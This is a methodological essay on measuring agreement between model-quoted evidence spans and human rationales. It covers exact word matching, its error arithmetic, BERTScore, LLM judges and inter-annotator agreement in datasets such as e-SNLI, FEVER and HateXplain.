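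Coverage only measures how many of the rationale's words occur somewhere in the input. The person may not have been referring to those occurrences, so high coverage does not mean the matches are right.

### Missed words

Banerjee and colleagues name two causes of missed matches. One is inflection, as with "rain" and "raining". The other is paraphrase, where the person uses a synonym or rewords the input.

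The two-token minimum is a third cause, and it may be the most damaging one in short explanations. In the dog example, a wet brown dog swims towards a camera in the premise, and a dog sleeps in his bed in the hypothesis. The words "swims" and "sleeping" make the pair contradictory. Both appear in the explanation spelled as in the input, but the rule discards them because their neighbours differ, and it keeps only "A dog" in the hypothesis.

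A model that quotes "dog swims" and "is sleeping" would then score 0, while a model that quotes only "A dog", which is irrelevant to the contradiction, would score 1.00.

Stacey and colleagues had earlier allowed single-word matches between e-SNLI explanations and the input. They excluded stop words because free-text matching would select many of them incorrectly. In the dog example, their method picks "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog". Against that reference, the model that quotes "dog swims" and "is sleeping" scores 0.75.

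Translation adds misses unrelated to how people explain themselves, because a translation system can render the same English word differently in the input and the rationale. In the printed Chinese example, "umbrella" is *san* in the premise and *yusan* in the hypothesis. Both are correct, so bilingual annotators would accept them and the translation check would not catch the inconsistency. Part of the lower coverage outside English may therefore come from inconsistent translation.

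Fuzzy matching, which accepts words with similar spellings, recovers some of these words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses it to trace generated biographies back to their source sentences, accepting pairs whose spelling is at least 75% similar. This threshold would not help with the umbrella pair, because "rain" and "raining" are at most 73% similar under the usual formulas, and "taking" and "took" are much less similar. But it would match "sleeping" with "sweeping" (88%) and "1953" with "1954" (exactly 75%). Matching the two years makes sense when tracing a sentence that contains a small error, but in claim verification, a wrong year may be why a claim is false.

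### False matches

Exact matching can also add words that the person did not mean as evidence, most often function words. In "an umbrella", the word "an" counts as evidence only because it precedes a noun that both texts contain. People rarely highlight such words. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that e-SNLI annotators highlighted about 18% of the words, largely nouns, verbs and adjectives.

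The printed Hindi alignment includes a more misleading match, *isliye* ("therefore"). In the premise, this word links the rain to the umbrella. In the rationale, it introduces the conclusion that the statement is correct, so the annotator was not citing it as evidence. The Bengali alignment has the same error with *tai*.

Words that occur more than once in the input cause another kind of false match. The umbrella rationale is about what the premise states, but the rule also marks "an umbrella" in the hypothesis. A model that correctly quotes only the premise gets a lower score for leaving out the second occurrence.

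Some explanations copy so much of the input that matching selects nearly everything. One entailment item in *LiTEx* describes two women walking down a sidewalk in a downtown area. The annotator wrote the whole hypothesis, then "is a rephrase of", then the whole premise. The rule finds 19 of the explanation's 23 words in the input and adds all 19 words of the input to the reference. The explanation has one of the highest coverages among the 20 items, but it gives little information about which words matter. A model would need to quote the whole input to get a perfect score.

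Matching on characters creates its own false matches. The two-token minimum becomes a two-character minimum, which is reasonable in Chinese, where a character usually carries meaning. But in Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, characters are closer to letters, and two texts on the same subject will share many two-character sequences by chance.

In the English umbrella pair, matching letters within words finds 29 of the rationale's 65 letters, raising coverage from 0.17 to 0.45. Some of the added matches are right, such as "rain" in "raining", but others are accidental, such as the "he" in "the" matching the "he" in "she".

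Character-level matching should also find some words that Banerjee and colleagues count as missed. In their Arabic example, *al-matar* ("the rain") fails to match *tumtir* ("it rains"). Character-level matching would pair them, because Arabic script usually omits short vowels and both written words contain the same three letters in a row. The published coverage may therefore come from matching words rather than characters in Arabic too, which would fit the low figure.

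### Locating the model's quotations

The model's side of the comparison also depends on string matching, because the software must find each quotation in the input to turn it into a span. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) reports that models sometimes quoted spans that did not occur in the source, even when instructed to copy verbatim.

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, found that models tend to correct irregularities in text they copy. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, copied "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens", and the missing spaces made the match fail. The paper's method prevents this by restricting the model, while it writes a quotation, to text that continues a span of the input.

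When a phrase occurs more than once, Banerjee and colleagues' method does not resolve which occurrence the model means, and they do not ask the model to number it. Asking for this number raised Llama's F1 from 48.5% to 86.5% on an artificial task in which only some occurrences of a pattern were correct.

### Whether the score is a lower bound

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses paraphrases. They argue that the true overlap can only be higher than the measured one, so they recommend reading their scores as lower bounds, especially for Arabic and Bengali.

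Losing part of the human reference can lower or raise F1. It can reduce the number of shared tokens, but it also shrinks the denominator, which is the combined size of the two selections.

Let the full reference contain h tokens. The model cites m tokens, s of which are in the reference, so F1 = 2s/(m + h). Now suppose that matching drops d tokens from the reference, and that the model had cited k of those. The measured score is:

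F1 after matching = 2(s − k) / (m + h − d)

Comparing this with the original score shows that F1 rises whenever

k/d < F1/2

Here k/d is the share of the dropped tokens that the model cited, and F1 is the original score. If the original score is 0.60, matching raises it when the model cited less than 30% of the dropped tokens. Matching cannot raise any original score if the model cited at least half of the dropped tokens.

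For example, suppose the true reference has 10 tokens and the model cites 4 of them and nothing else. Its F1 is 8/14 = 0.57. If matching finds only those 4 tokens, the reference becomes identical to the model's citation and the measured F1 is 1.00, which in this case is an upper bound on the true score.

Something similar could happen with the pickup truck item from e-SNLI. The explanation is that the man leans over a pickup truck and is therefore touching it. The stated rule matches "leans over a pickup truck" and "is touching", so a model that quotes these two phrases scores 1.00. But the annotator also mentioned the man, who appears in both sentences, and used "it" for the truck in the hypothesis. Adding "man" twice and "truck" once to the reference lowers the score to 0.82.

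The argument for a lower bound is nevertheless reasonable for many items. If matching drops tokens at random, the share of them that the model cited is, on average, its recall, s/h. This is always higher than F1/2, which is s/(m + h), so random losses lower the score on average. Losing the words that matter most lowers it more, since a good model is especially likely to have cited them. In the umbrella pair, matching drops "raining" and "took", both of which the model had cited.

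Losses raise the score when they fall mainly on words that the model left out. This could be common if models and annotators tend to copy the same prominent phrases and annotators refer to everything else with pronouns and synonyms. Coverage alone is not enough to tell how common it is, because it measures how much of the rationale the matching missed, not whether the model cited the missed text.

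The argument also leaves out false matches. If matching wrongly adds *a* tokens to the reference and the model cited *b* of them, F1 rises whenever *b*/*a* is greater than F1/2. Models that quote whole phrases often cite the function words that matching adds.

The umbrella pair shows both effects. If the true reference highlights "raining", "took" and "umbrella", the F1 is 0.67. Dropping "raining" and "took" lowers it to 0.29. Adding "an" in the premise and "an umbrella" in the hypothesis then raises it to 0.40, because the model had quoted the first "an". The final score is still below 0.67, as Banerjee and colleagues would expect, but false matches offset part of the loss.

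### Whether the error cancels between conditions

The study's conclusions depend on differences between conditions, so errors in the individual scores might not matter. The input and the human rationale are the same whether the model's explanation is in Hindi or English, so any mistake in the reference is the same in both conditions.

Its effect on the score need not be. If the model quotes equally many tokens in both conditions, and matching drops tokens at random, both scores shrink by the same factor on average. The measured difference then has the right direction but is too small. If the quotations differ in length or content, the direction can change. Take a true reference of 10 tokens, of which matching finds 4:

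| What the model cites | F1 with the true reference | F1 after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of the true tokens, including the 4 that matching finds | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Only the 4 tokens that matching finds | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The more complete citation scores higher against the true reference but lower after matching. This matters because models can quote less of the text when they explain themselves in English. In an extended Hindi version of the umbrella example, the model quotes both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella" when explaining itself in Hindi, but only "it was raining" when explaining itself in English.

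Banerjee and colleagues report span agreements of 0.67 and 0.50 for these two citations. If agreement is counted in words, both figures fit only a 12-word reference that includes everything the model quoted. The whole premise is 12 words long. A short explanation in someone's own words is unlikely to match a whole premise, so here too the numbers do not seem to come from the stated rule.

Banerjee and colleagues also wrongly conclude that their finding of a divergence is more robust because the true differences between conditions "may be even smaller than reported". Smaller true differences would make it less robust. They do have separate support from BERTScore, a measure based on meaning, which mostly changed in the same direction as span agreement.

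Comparisons between languages are less reliable, because coverage ranges from 0.47 to 0.72 and the unit is words in one language and characters in the rest. Lower coverage does not consistently come with lower scores. On e-SNLI, Llama3.1-8B reached a span agreement of 0.545 in Hindi with native explanations and 0.453 in English, although coverage was higher in English.

### Checking the matcher against highlights

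e-SNLI offers a direct way to test the matching, because the annotator who wrote each explanation had first highlighted words in the same pair. A researcher could run the matcher on the English explanations and calculate its precision and recall against the highlights. Banerjee and colleagues do not report such a test. They could also have used the highlights as the reference, as DeYoung and colleagues did, and transferred them to the translations with the method they used for HateXplain. Then e-SNLI would not have needed any matching.

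One reason to use the explanations anyway is that annotators could write about the premise of a neutral pair but could not highlight it. An explanation may therefore refer to evidence that the annotator could not highlight, so a disagreement between the two would not always be a matching error.

People can convert free-text rationales into spans quite consistently. For *LiTEx*, two annotators read 201 e-SNLI items with their explanations and marked the parts of the premise and hypothesis that supported each explanation. Their selections had an average IoU of 0.889 with each other. The matcher performs the same task, so selections like these would be a good standard for it. The annotators' IoU with the original e-SNLI highlights was lower, at 0.659 for one and 0.712 for the other, so even a matcher as good as a careful reader would differ noticeably from the highlights.

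Jiang and colleagues collected at least 10 annotations for each of 122 inference items. Annotators chose a label, explained it in their own words, and highlighted the words most relevant to the explanation. On average, the explanations contained 57% of the highlighted words.

A matcher that looks for identical words would miss the other 43%. Even with no false matches, a recall of 0.57 would give it an F1 of about 0.73 against the highlight. The two-token minimum would lower recall further, because many of the repeated words stand alone.

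The figure could differ for e-SNLI. Jiang and colleagues told annotators not to simply repeat the sentences, and their explanations averaged 28.7 tokens, compared with 13.3 in e-SNLI. Their annotators could also highlight by dragging the cursor, and many marked whole clauses when the explanation discussed only a few words. In e-SNLI, annotators had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling, which guarantees a recall of about 0.50 for a matcher that accepts single words.

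Matched words carry useful information, at least when the matcher accepts single words and leaves out stop words. Stacey and colleagues trained a classifier to pay more attention to the words their matching selected. Accuracy on the development set rose from 89.89% to 90.35%, close to the 90.41% reached with the highlights. When they shuffled the selected positions at random, accuracy on the test set fell to 89.50%, below the 89.77% of a classifier trained without explanations.

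The classifier learns from about 550,000 items, so its training can tolerate errors in many of them. But span agreement compares the model's quotation with the matched words for each item, so if those words are wrong or missing, that item's score is wrong.

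## Whether meaning-based scores solve the paraphrase problem

Exact matching gives no credit for "taking" when the input has "took". Meaning-based scores can give credit for such pairs because they compare numerical representations of words instead of their spelling. Banerjee and colleagues used BERTScore, a common score of this kind, to check their span agreement results.

### How BERTScore works

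Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed BERTScore for comparing machine translations and image captions with references written by people. They objected that counting shared words can reward the wrong sentence. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", older scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore has five steps:

1. Run both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). The vector depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself.
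2. Compute the cosine similarity of each token in one text with each token in the other. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.
3. For each token in the human text, take its highest similarity with any token in the model's text. The average of these values is recall.
4. Do the same for each token in the model's text. This average is precision.
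5. Take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is F1.

"Took" and "taking" have similar vectors because BERT learned its vectors by predicting missing words from their context, and forms of the same verb occur in similar contexts. Suppose the model cites "she took an umbrella" and the person writes "taking an umbrella". These similarities are invented for illustration:

| Model's words | taking | an | umbrella |
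|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| took | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| an | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| umbrella | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The best match scores for the person's three words are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so recall is 0.90. The best match scores for the model's four words are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so precision is 0.80. F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.57 if only identical words count.

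Even "she", which has no counterpart in the person's text, contributes 0.50. Unrelated texts can therefore score well above 0, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores in practice fall in a narrow range. Their correction subtracts a baseline *b*, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and divides the result by 1 − *b*. With a baseline of 0.60, the 0.85 above would become 0.62. The correction makes scores easier to read but does not change the ranking of texts.

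### The check on span agreement

Banerjee and colleagues used multilingual BERT to compute BERTScore between the model's quotations and the human rationales. They report that BERTScore was on average 0.17 higher than span agreement on e-SNLI. They attribute the difference to inflected forms and synonyms that exact matching misses.

The difference is weak evidence for that explanation. HateXplain's rationales are highlights, so exact matching has no paraphrases to miss, yet BERTScore is still 0.22 higher than span agreement. The reported gap on e-SNLI is smaller, at 0.18. BERTScore gives partial credit to unrelated words, so it would probably be higher than span agreement even if exact matching missed nothing.

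Banerjee and colleagues also report that the gap is largest for Arabic (0.21) and Bengali (0.19), and link this to the many word forms in these languages. Their tables show a different pattern. The languages below are in order of coverage, from the highest to the lowest:

| Language | Mean gap on e-SNLI | Mean gap on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.22 |
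| Hindi | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Bengali | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Arabic | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Arabic has the smallest gap, even though exact matching finds the smallest share of the rationale there. If the gap measured missed word forms, Arabic should have one of the largest gaps.

It matters more whether the two scores agree about the effect of switching from native-language to English explanations. Banerjee and colleagues report that both scores moved in the same direction in 42 of 48 cases. But three tasks, four languages and two models make only 24 comparisons, and in their tables the scores move in the same direction in all 24.

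The total of 48 counts each comparison in "2 directions". Reversing a comparison cannot turn agreement into disagreement, so each task should have an even number of agreements, but the reported numbers for e-SNLI and HateXplain are odd (15 and 13 out of 16).

The reported correlation of 0.88 between the two scores also seems too low. The tables list 18 pairs of averages for each task, and these correlate at 0.98 on e-SNLI, 0.95 on FEVER and 0.98 on HateXplain.

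The agreement is therefore stronger than the paper claims, and it is good evidence that the ordering of the conditions does not depend on counting only identical words. For example, span agreement for Qwen's Chinese quotations on e-SNLI fell from 0.597 to 0.516 when the explanations were in English. BERTScore also fell, from 0.738 to 0.689, which would not be expected if the drop in span agreement came only from splitting Chinese text into characters.

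Banerjee and colleagues conclude that span agreement is "a valid proxy" because the two scores agree. That conclusion is too strong if they mean a proxy for plausibility, because both scores compare the same quotations with the same human rationales. If an annotator gave a poor reason, or only one of several good ones, a model that repeats it does well on both scores. To show that either score tracks plausibility, researchers would need people to judge the explanations.

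The two scores may also be less independent than they seem. Banerjee and colleagues do not say whether they gave BERTScore the full written e-SNLI explanation or only the words that exact matching had found. If they gave it only the matched words, BERTScore could not recover "rain" and "taking", because the matcher had already dropped them. If they gave it the full explanation, phrases such as "the premise states" lower the score of a model that quotes the right evidence.

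They add that multilingual BERT may favour English and so overestimate similarity when the explanation is in English. This is probably not a problem here, because BERTScore compares the quotations with the rationale, and both are in the language of the input regardless of the explanation's language.

### Similar words with different facts

Meaning-based scores can also give a high score to a text whose facts are wrong. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing only the numbers and dates in financial sentences. BERTScore gave "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%" a similarity of 0.976. It gave the versions with "3.56%" and "4%" a lower score, 0.964, although those figures are much closer.

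This happens because BERT splits "3.56" into three tokens, while "4" and "40" are one token each. Two of the three tokens in "3.56" have no good match in the other sentence, whereas "4" pairs easily with "40".

BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. Huang and colleagues made several versions of each sentence with different numbers, then checked whether BERTScore gave the version with the closest number a higher similarity to the original than the version with the farthest. It did so in 92% of cases when they changed the numbers at random, and in 83% when they used fixed rules such as shifting a date or adding a decimal place.

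Comparing changes across different sentences was harder. With the rule-based changes, BERTScore picked the pair with the smaller numerical difference only 48% of the time, which is about chance. A version of BERT further trained on financial documents did no better.

Reversing a finding can change the score just as little. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark for summarising medical research, compared conclusions that models drew from correct sources with conclusions drawn from negated ones. Average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the correct sources and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones. For four of the six models, the conclusions based on negated sources scored slightly higher.

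Exact matching has a similar weakness. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, expect BERTScore to be high for "Jan chodí do práce" ("Jan goes to work") and its negation, which only changes "chodí" to "nechodí". Word-overlap F1 is also fairly high for this pair, at 0.75, because three of the four words are identical.

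A model that quotes the input verbatim cannot change a number, but it can quote the wrong one. In the soccer pair, five children play in the premise and ten in the hypothesis. Suppose the person marks "five children" and the model cites only "ten children". F1 by position is 0 because the two selections are in different sentences. BERTScore would probably be high, since it ignores position and the phrases differ only in the decisive number.

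### Text scores and human ratings

An early test compared text scores with people's ratings of free-text explanations. Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, collected explanations that four models wrote for their answers about images. Three people rated whether each explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no". The study covered 3,566 explanations and ten scores. These are the rank correlations with the ratings for three of the scores:

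| Dataset | BERTScore | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X (questions about images) | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.399 |
| e-SNLI-VE (e-SNLI with images as premises) | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.131 |
| VCR (questions about film scenes) | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.050 |
| All three | 0.293 | 0.288 | 0.238 |

ROUGE-L matches identical words in the same order, while METEOR also matches words with the same stem and synonyms from a list. BERTScore had the highest overall correlation of the ten scores, at 0.293, but that is low and hardly better than METEOR's.

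Recognizing paraphrases doesn't fully solve the problem, because two good explanations can give different reasons for the same answer. Kayser and colleagues give the example of asking whether a girl in a picture is happy. Her big smile and a goal by her team can both be good explanations for "yes", but even a perfect paraphrase detector would mark one down if the annotator had written the other. Kayser and colleagues suggest that correlations were lowest on VCR because its explanations are more complex or speculative, which leaves more ways to explain the same answer.

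The models in this study were much weaker than current ones, and two of them wrote their explanations with GPT-2. But more recent work has found similar limits. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews automatic scores and finds that meaning-based ones generally agree better with human evaluations than word overlap does, though it warns that they may lose this advantage in tasks that depend on factual accuracy.

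### Model judges

A language model can also read both texts and decide whether they are equivalent. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) compared this method with word overlap. Its benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the films that won a particular award.

Their software pairs each item in a model's list with an item in the reference list, then scores the pairs in two ways. ROUGE-F1 accepts a pair if its ROUGE-1 score, which is F1 over shared words, is above 0.5. For LLM-Judge-F1, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B grades each pair as correct or incorrect.

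Word overlap can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer. "Championship game" and "title game" share one of two words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.50 and the pair fails. If the reference is "New England Patriots, 2000, 2019" and the model gives 2002 as the first year, four of the five words still match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.80 and the pair passes. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's instructions to the judge include this error as an example of an incorrect answer.

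People graded 3,313 list items. The model judge agreed with them on 92.8% (a kappa of 0.793), and word overlap on 89.3% (0.735). This is a modest advantage, but the choice of score can matter much more for particular questions. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show this:

| Type of list | ROUGE-F1 | LLM-Judge-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (names only) | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Complex (names with several details) | 39.0 | 22.4 |

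In a complex list, one wrong detail makes the whole item incorrect but leaves most of its words unchanged. The judge was slightly too strict on these lists. Across three models, average F1 was 0.160 when the judge scored the lists and 0.185 when people did.

The judge's results did not depend much on its size. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran replaced the judge with a 4-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.97.

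These results may not apply to human rationales. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran note that paraphrase is rare in their lists, which are mostly names, dates, numbers and titles. Their study is therefore better evidence that a judge can catch wrong facts than that it can recognise a paraphrased reason.

Makaiová and colleagues tested scores on full sentences. Four systems extracted factual claims from 60 Czech news comments, and people chose between their outputs. When the systems knew how many claims to extract, people preferred Claude Sonnet 3.7, then GPT-4.1, then GPT-4.1 with added context, then GPT-4o mini. A Phi-4 judge ranked them in the same order, though only 0.1 points out of 100 separated second and third place. BERTScore put GPT-4.1 with added context first. But edit similarity, which compares only spelling, also put Claude Sonnet 3.7 first, so the sample is too small to show which method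 is best.

A judge also needs a definition of equivalence, which is hard to write. The *ListQA* instructions, which build on those of an earlier benchmark, require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, but they accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73 metres. They also count an item as incorrect if it adds information that the judge cannot check against the reference. Applied to rationales, this rule would penalise a model for giving a second good reason that the annotator left out.

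### Better ways to find the evidence

BERTScore and model judges rate how similar two texts are, but they don't identify which words of the input the annotator meant. Researchers who want to keep token-level F1 can instead improve the step that converts a written explanation into token positions in the input.

The simplest improvement is lemmatising, which reduces words to their dictionary forms. "Took" and "taking" both become "take", and "raining" becomes "rain". Stemming, which only strips endings, would fix "raining" but not "took". For the umbrella pair, with the same two quotations from the premise as before, the score depends on how the researcher matches the written explanation to the input:

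| Matching method | Positions found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical words, at least two in a row | 7, 8, 11, 12 | 0.40 |
| Dictionary forms, at least two in a row | 6, 7, 8, 11, 12 | 0.55 |
| Dictionary forms, single words allowed, no stop words | 3, 6, 8, 12, 16 | 0.75 |
| The same, in the premise only | 3, 6, 8 | 1.00 |

The last two rows also exclude stop words from the model's quotations. Lemmatising helps, but dropping the two-word minimum helps more, because "rain" stands alone in the explanation. The last row takes into account that the explanation is about what "the premise states", which lemmatising and exact matching cannot do.

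Lemmatising does not help with synonyms or pronouns, and it needs separate tools for each language. METEOR also depends on language-specific resources. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that it fully supported only five languages, while BERT models covered 104.

A researcher could also use word vectors to find synonyms, by linking each word of the explanation to the input word with the most similar vector and using the positions of those input words as the reference. But some input word is always the most similar, so this method would also link "hypothesis" and "supports" to something unless the researcher sets a cutoff. A cutoff low enough to catch synonyms might also link "five" to "ten".

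Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tried vectors instead of word overlap for a related step, pairing the items of two lists. The change left more than 90% of the scores the same and moved the averages by less than 0.002. Their lists contain few paraphrases, so this result is weak evidence of how well vectors would work on free-text rationales.

A language model could also read the explanation and mark the words it refers to, as the annotators for *LiTEx* did by hand. It could work out what a pronoun stands for and leave the hypothesis unmarked when the explanation is only about the premise. But the reference would then partly reflect the model's reading, so researchers would need to check a sample of its markings against human ones.

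Collecting highlights from the start avoids the conversion, and workers can still write explanations. When Kayser and colleagues collected new explanations for neutral items, they had workers provide both, as in e-SNLI.

Highlights cannot contain reasons that are missing from the text, though, such as the general knowledge in the race dog example.

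## How far people agree with one another about the evidence

Even when people highlight the text directly, so that no matching is needed, they rarely mark exactly the same words, so a model's F1 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score on the same task. DeYoung and colleagues report almost the same token-level F1 for one model on FEVER (0.523) and another on CoS-E (0.519). People scored 0.871 on FEVER but only 0.654 on CoS-E, so the CoS-E model came much closer to human performance.

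Agreement between people is a reference point for a model's score, but models can exceed it. Researchers have often treated it as a ceiling, and the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that it approximates the best performance a classifier can reach. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), however, models that classified brain-wave recordings matched the labels of one dataset more closely than experts usually match each other. A single team had labelled that dataset, and a model can learn one team's habits.

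### Agreement in the ERASER datasets

DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement for six of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | F1 | Kappa | Annotators per document | Documents | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.871 | 0.854 | 2 | 24 | A team member with the existing highlights |
| Film reviews | 0.799 | 0.712 | 2 | 96 | Each annotator with the majority |
| e-SNLI | 0.799 | 0.743 | 3 | 9,807 | Each annotator with the majority |
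| MultiRC | 0.749 | 0.728 | 2 | 99 | A team member with the existing highlights |
| CoS-E | 0.654 | 0.619 | 2 | 100 | A team member with the existing highlights |
| BoolQ | 0.617 | 0.618 | 3 | 199 | Each annotator with the majority |

They have no agreement figure for Evidence Inference because only one medical professional annotated each document. They expected agreement among such experts to be high but did not measure it.

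FEVER has the highest agreement, probably in part because its annotators chose whole sentences from documents of about 12 sentences. Two people who choose the same sentence agree on every word in it. BoolQ was a harder task. Crowd workers marked all the evidence in documents of 800 to 1,500 tokens, which paid $1.50 and took 21 minutes on average. DeYoung and colleagues say this was longer than they had expected.

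The FEVER figure is also uncertain. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals. With 24 documents and a standard deviation of 0.197, the 95% interval for FEVER runs from roughly 0.79 to 0.95. For e-SNLI, the interval extends only about 0.003 on either side of the average.

### Comparing people with their own majority

In three of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own choices. This makes agreement look higher than it is. *Disagreeing Rationales* prints three people's highlights for a HateXplain post that insults supporters of immigration:

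| Annotator | Words marked | Average F1 with the other two | F1 with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 3 | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.87 |

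The majority consists of the six words that at least two people marked, which happen to be the same six the first annotator marked. The 0.87 overstates how well any one annotator agrees with the others.

The effect is easiest to see in the film reviews, which had two annotators. A majority of two is both, so the reference contains only the words that both people marked. Each annotator therefore marked every word in the reference, which makes recall 1 however much the two disagree. DeYoung and colleagues report a recall of 0.989, and a single review in which the annotators shared no words would explain almost all of the shortfall from 1.

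Average precision on the film reviews was 0.693. The F1 between two annotators is the harmonic mean of their precisions against the words both marked, so it cannot exceed the average of the two. The two annotators' direct agreement was therefore at most 0.69, not 0.80.

Kappa does not remove the bias that comes from comparing people with a majority that includes their own votes. Suppose three people each mark a random quarter of a text. Their F1 with one another is about 0.25 and their kappa is 0. But a word that one of them marks has a 44% chance of being in the majority, because only one of the other two has to mark it too. Each person's F1 with the majority is then about 0.54, with a kappa of about 0.43.

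In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) compared two annotators directly. The annotators marked the words behind up to three moral labels for each Portuguese tweet. A discussion of their disagreements raised their F1 scores to between 0.63 and 0.70.

Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they compare each participant with a group average. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* gives two estimates of the ceiling. One includes the participant in the average and is slightly too high, and the other leaves the participant out and is a lower bound. Researchers could do the same for highlights with four or more annotators. With three, leaving one out means that the majority is only the words both remaining annotators marked, so comparing pairs of people is simpler.

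A model scored against a majority vote should be compared with a person who did not take part in the vote. A model that matches the majority can agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other, because the majority leaves out many individual quirks. For the post above, a model that cites the six majority words has an average F1 of 0.87 with the three annotators, whose average F1 with each other is 0.75.

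### Where a highlight starts and ends

People may choose the same evidence but mark different amounts of text around it. In the soccer pair, one person could mark "five" and "ten" and another "five children" and "ten children". The F1 between their selections is 0.67, although both noticed the same mismatch. DeYoung and colleagues point out that an extra token does not usually change the meaning.

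Some annotators habitually mark more than others. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) calls them "lumpers" and suggests that this habit affects dataset quality when each text has only one annotator. In its hate speech experiments, models did better with every word that any annotator had marked than with a stricter selection. Generous highlights may therefore contain useful evidence, even though they lower agreement.

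Instructions can reduce the variation. Trager and colleagues, for example, asked annotators for the smallest piece of text that conveys the moral sentiment. Having annotators choose whole sentences removes the problem, but then the highlight doesn't show which words matter.

### Different evidence that is equally good

If a film review complains about a dull plot and wooden acting, one person may mark "dull plot" and another "wooden acting". Their F1 is then 0, although either phrase is a good reason to call the review negative. Such mismatches are especially likely when annotators do not have to mark all the evidence, as in the original film-review guidelines.

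*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) examined how often annotators give different answers that are all correct. Three people described what each Reddit comment implied, choosing from fixed options for features such as whom it was about. They then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. At first, all three had given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the feature. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they considered them equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every feature.

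One comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was divine punishment. One annotator thought it was about harm to Muslim Turks, while the others thought it was about President Erdoğan or his government. They accepted all three descriptions.

This is only indirect evidence about highlights, since the annotators were describing what a comment meant. They also judged their own disagreements after seeing each other's answers, which may have made them more generous than an outsider. Schouten and colleagues included only comments that all three annotators had agreed had a toxic implication.

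### Different reasons for the same label

People can also choose the same label and highlight the same words for different reasons. *LiTEx* gives an example in which two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. The F1 between their highlights is 1, even though their reasons differ.

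To measure how common this is, the researchers sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight categories of reasoning. Six of the categories rely on the text, such as pointing out that two words have similar meanings or that the premise does not mention something. The other two rely on facts or on general knowledge about the world. Each item had explanations from three people, all for the same label. In 613 items (61%), the three explanations fell into more than one category.

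| Label | Items | Items with more than one category |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 78% |
| Neutral | 327 | 48% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 57% |

Some of this variety could come from one person giving two reasons, because the researchers split long explanations into parts. But splitting added only 102 parts, so for at least 511 items, different people must have given explanations in different categories. Classification errors will account for some of the rest, though two annotators agreed well on the categories in a separate sample (a kappa of 0.862).

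Items with more categories had less similar explanations, in both wording and meaning. Highlight length also varied by category. People who reasoned about sentence structure marked the most words, while those who used outside knowledge marked few, so differences in reasoning can lower F1 just because the highlights differ in length.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same categories to two datasets in which annotators chose the label themselves. One was LiveNLI, the 122 items collected by Jiang and colleagues, and the other was VariErr, with 500 items and four annotators. For LiveNLI, they selected four annotators who had 115 items in common. They then calculated how often two people's explanations of an item fell into the same category:

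| How the four annotators labelled the item | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four gave the same label | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three gave the same label | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two gave one label and two another | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| They gave three different labels | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Even when everyone chose the same label, 24% of the pairs in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI gave different kinds of reasons. But people who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label.

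Part of the difference comes from personal preference. One LiveNLI annotator used general world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. A model's score against only one of them would depend partly on whether it shared that person's style of reasoning.

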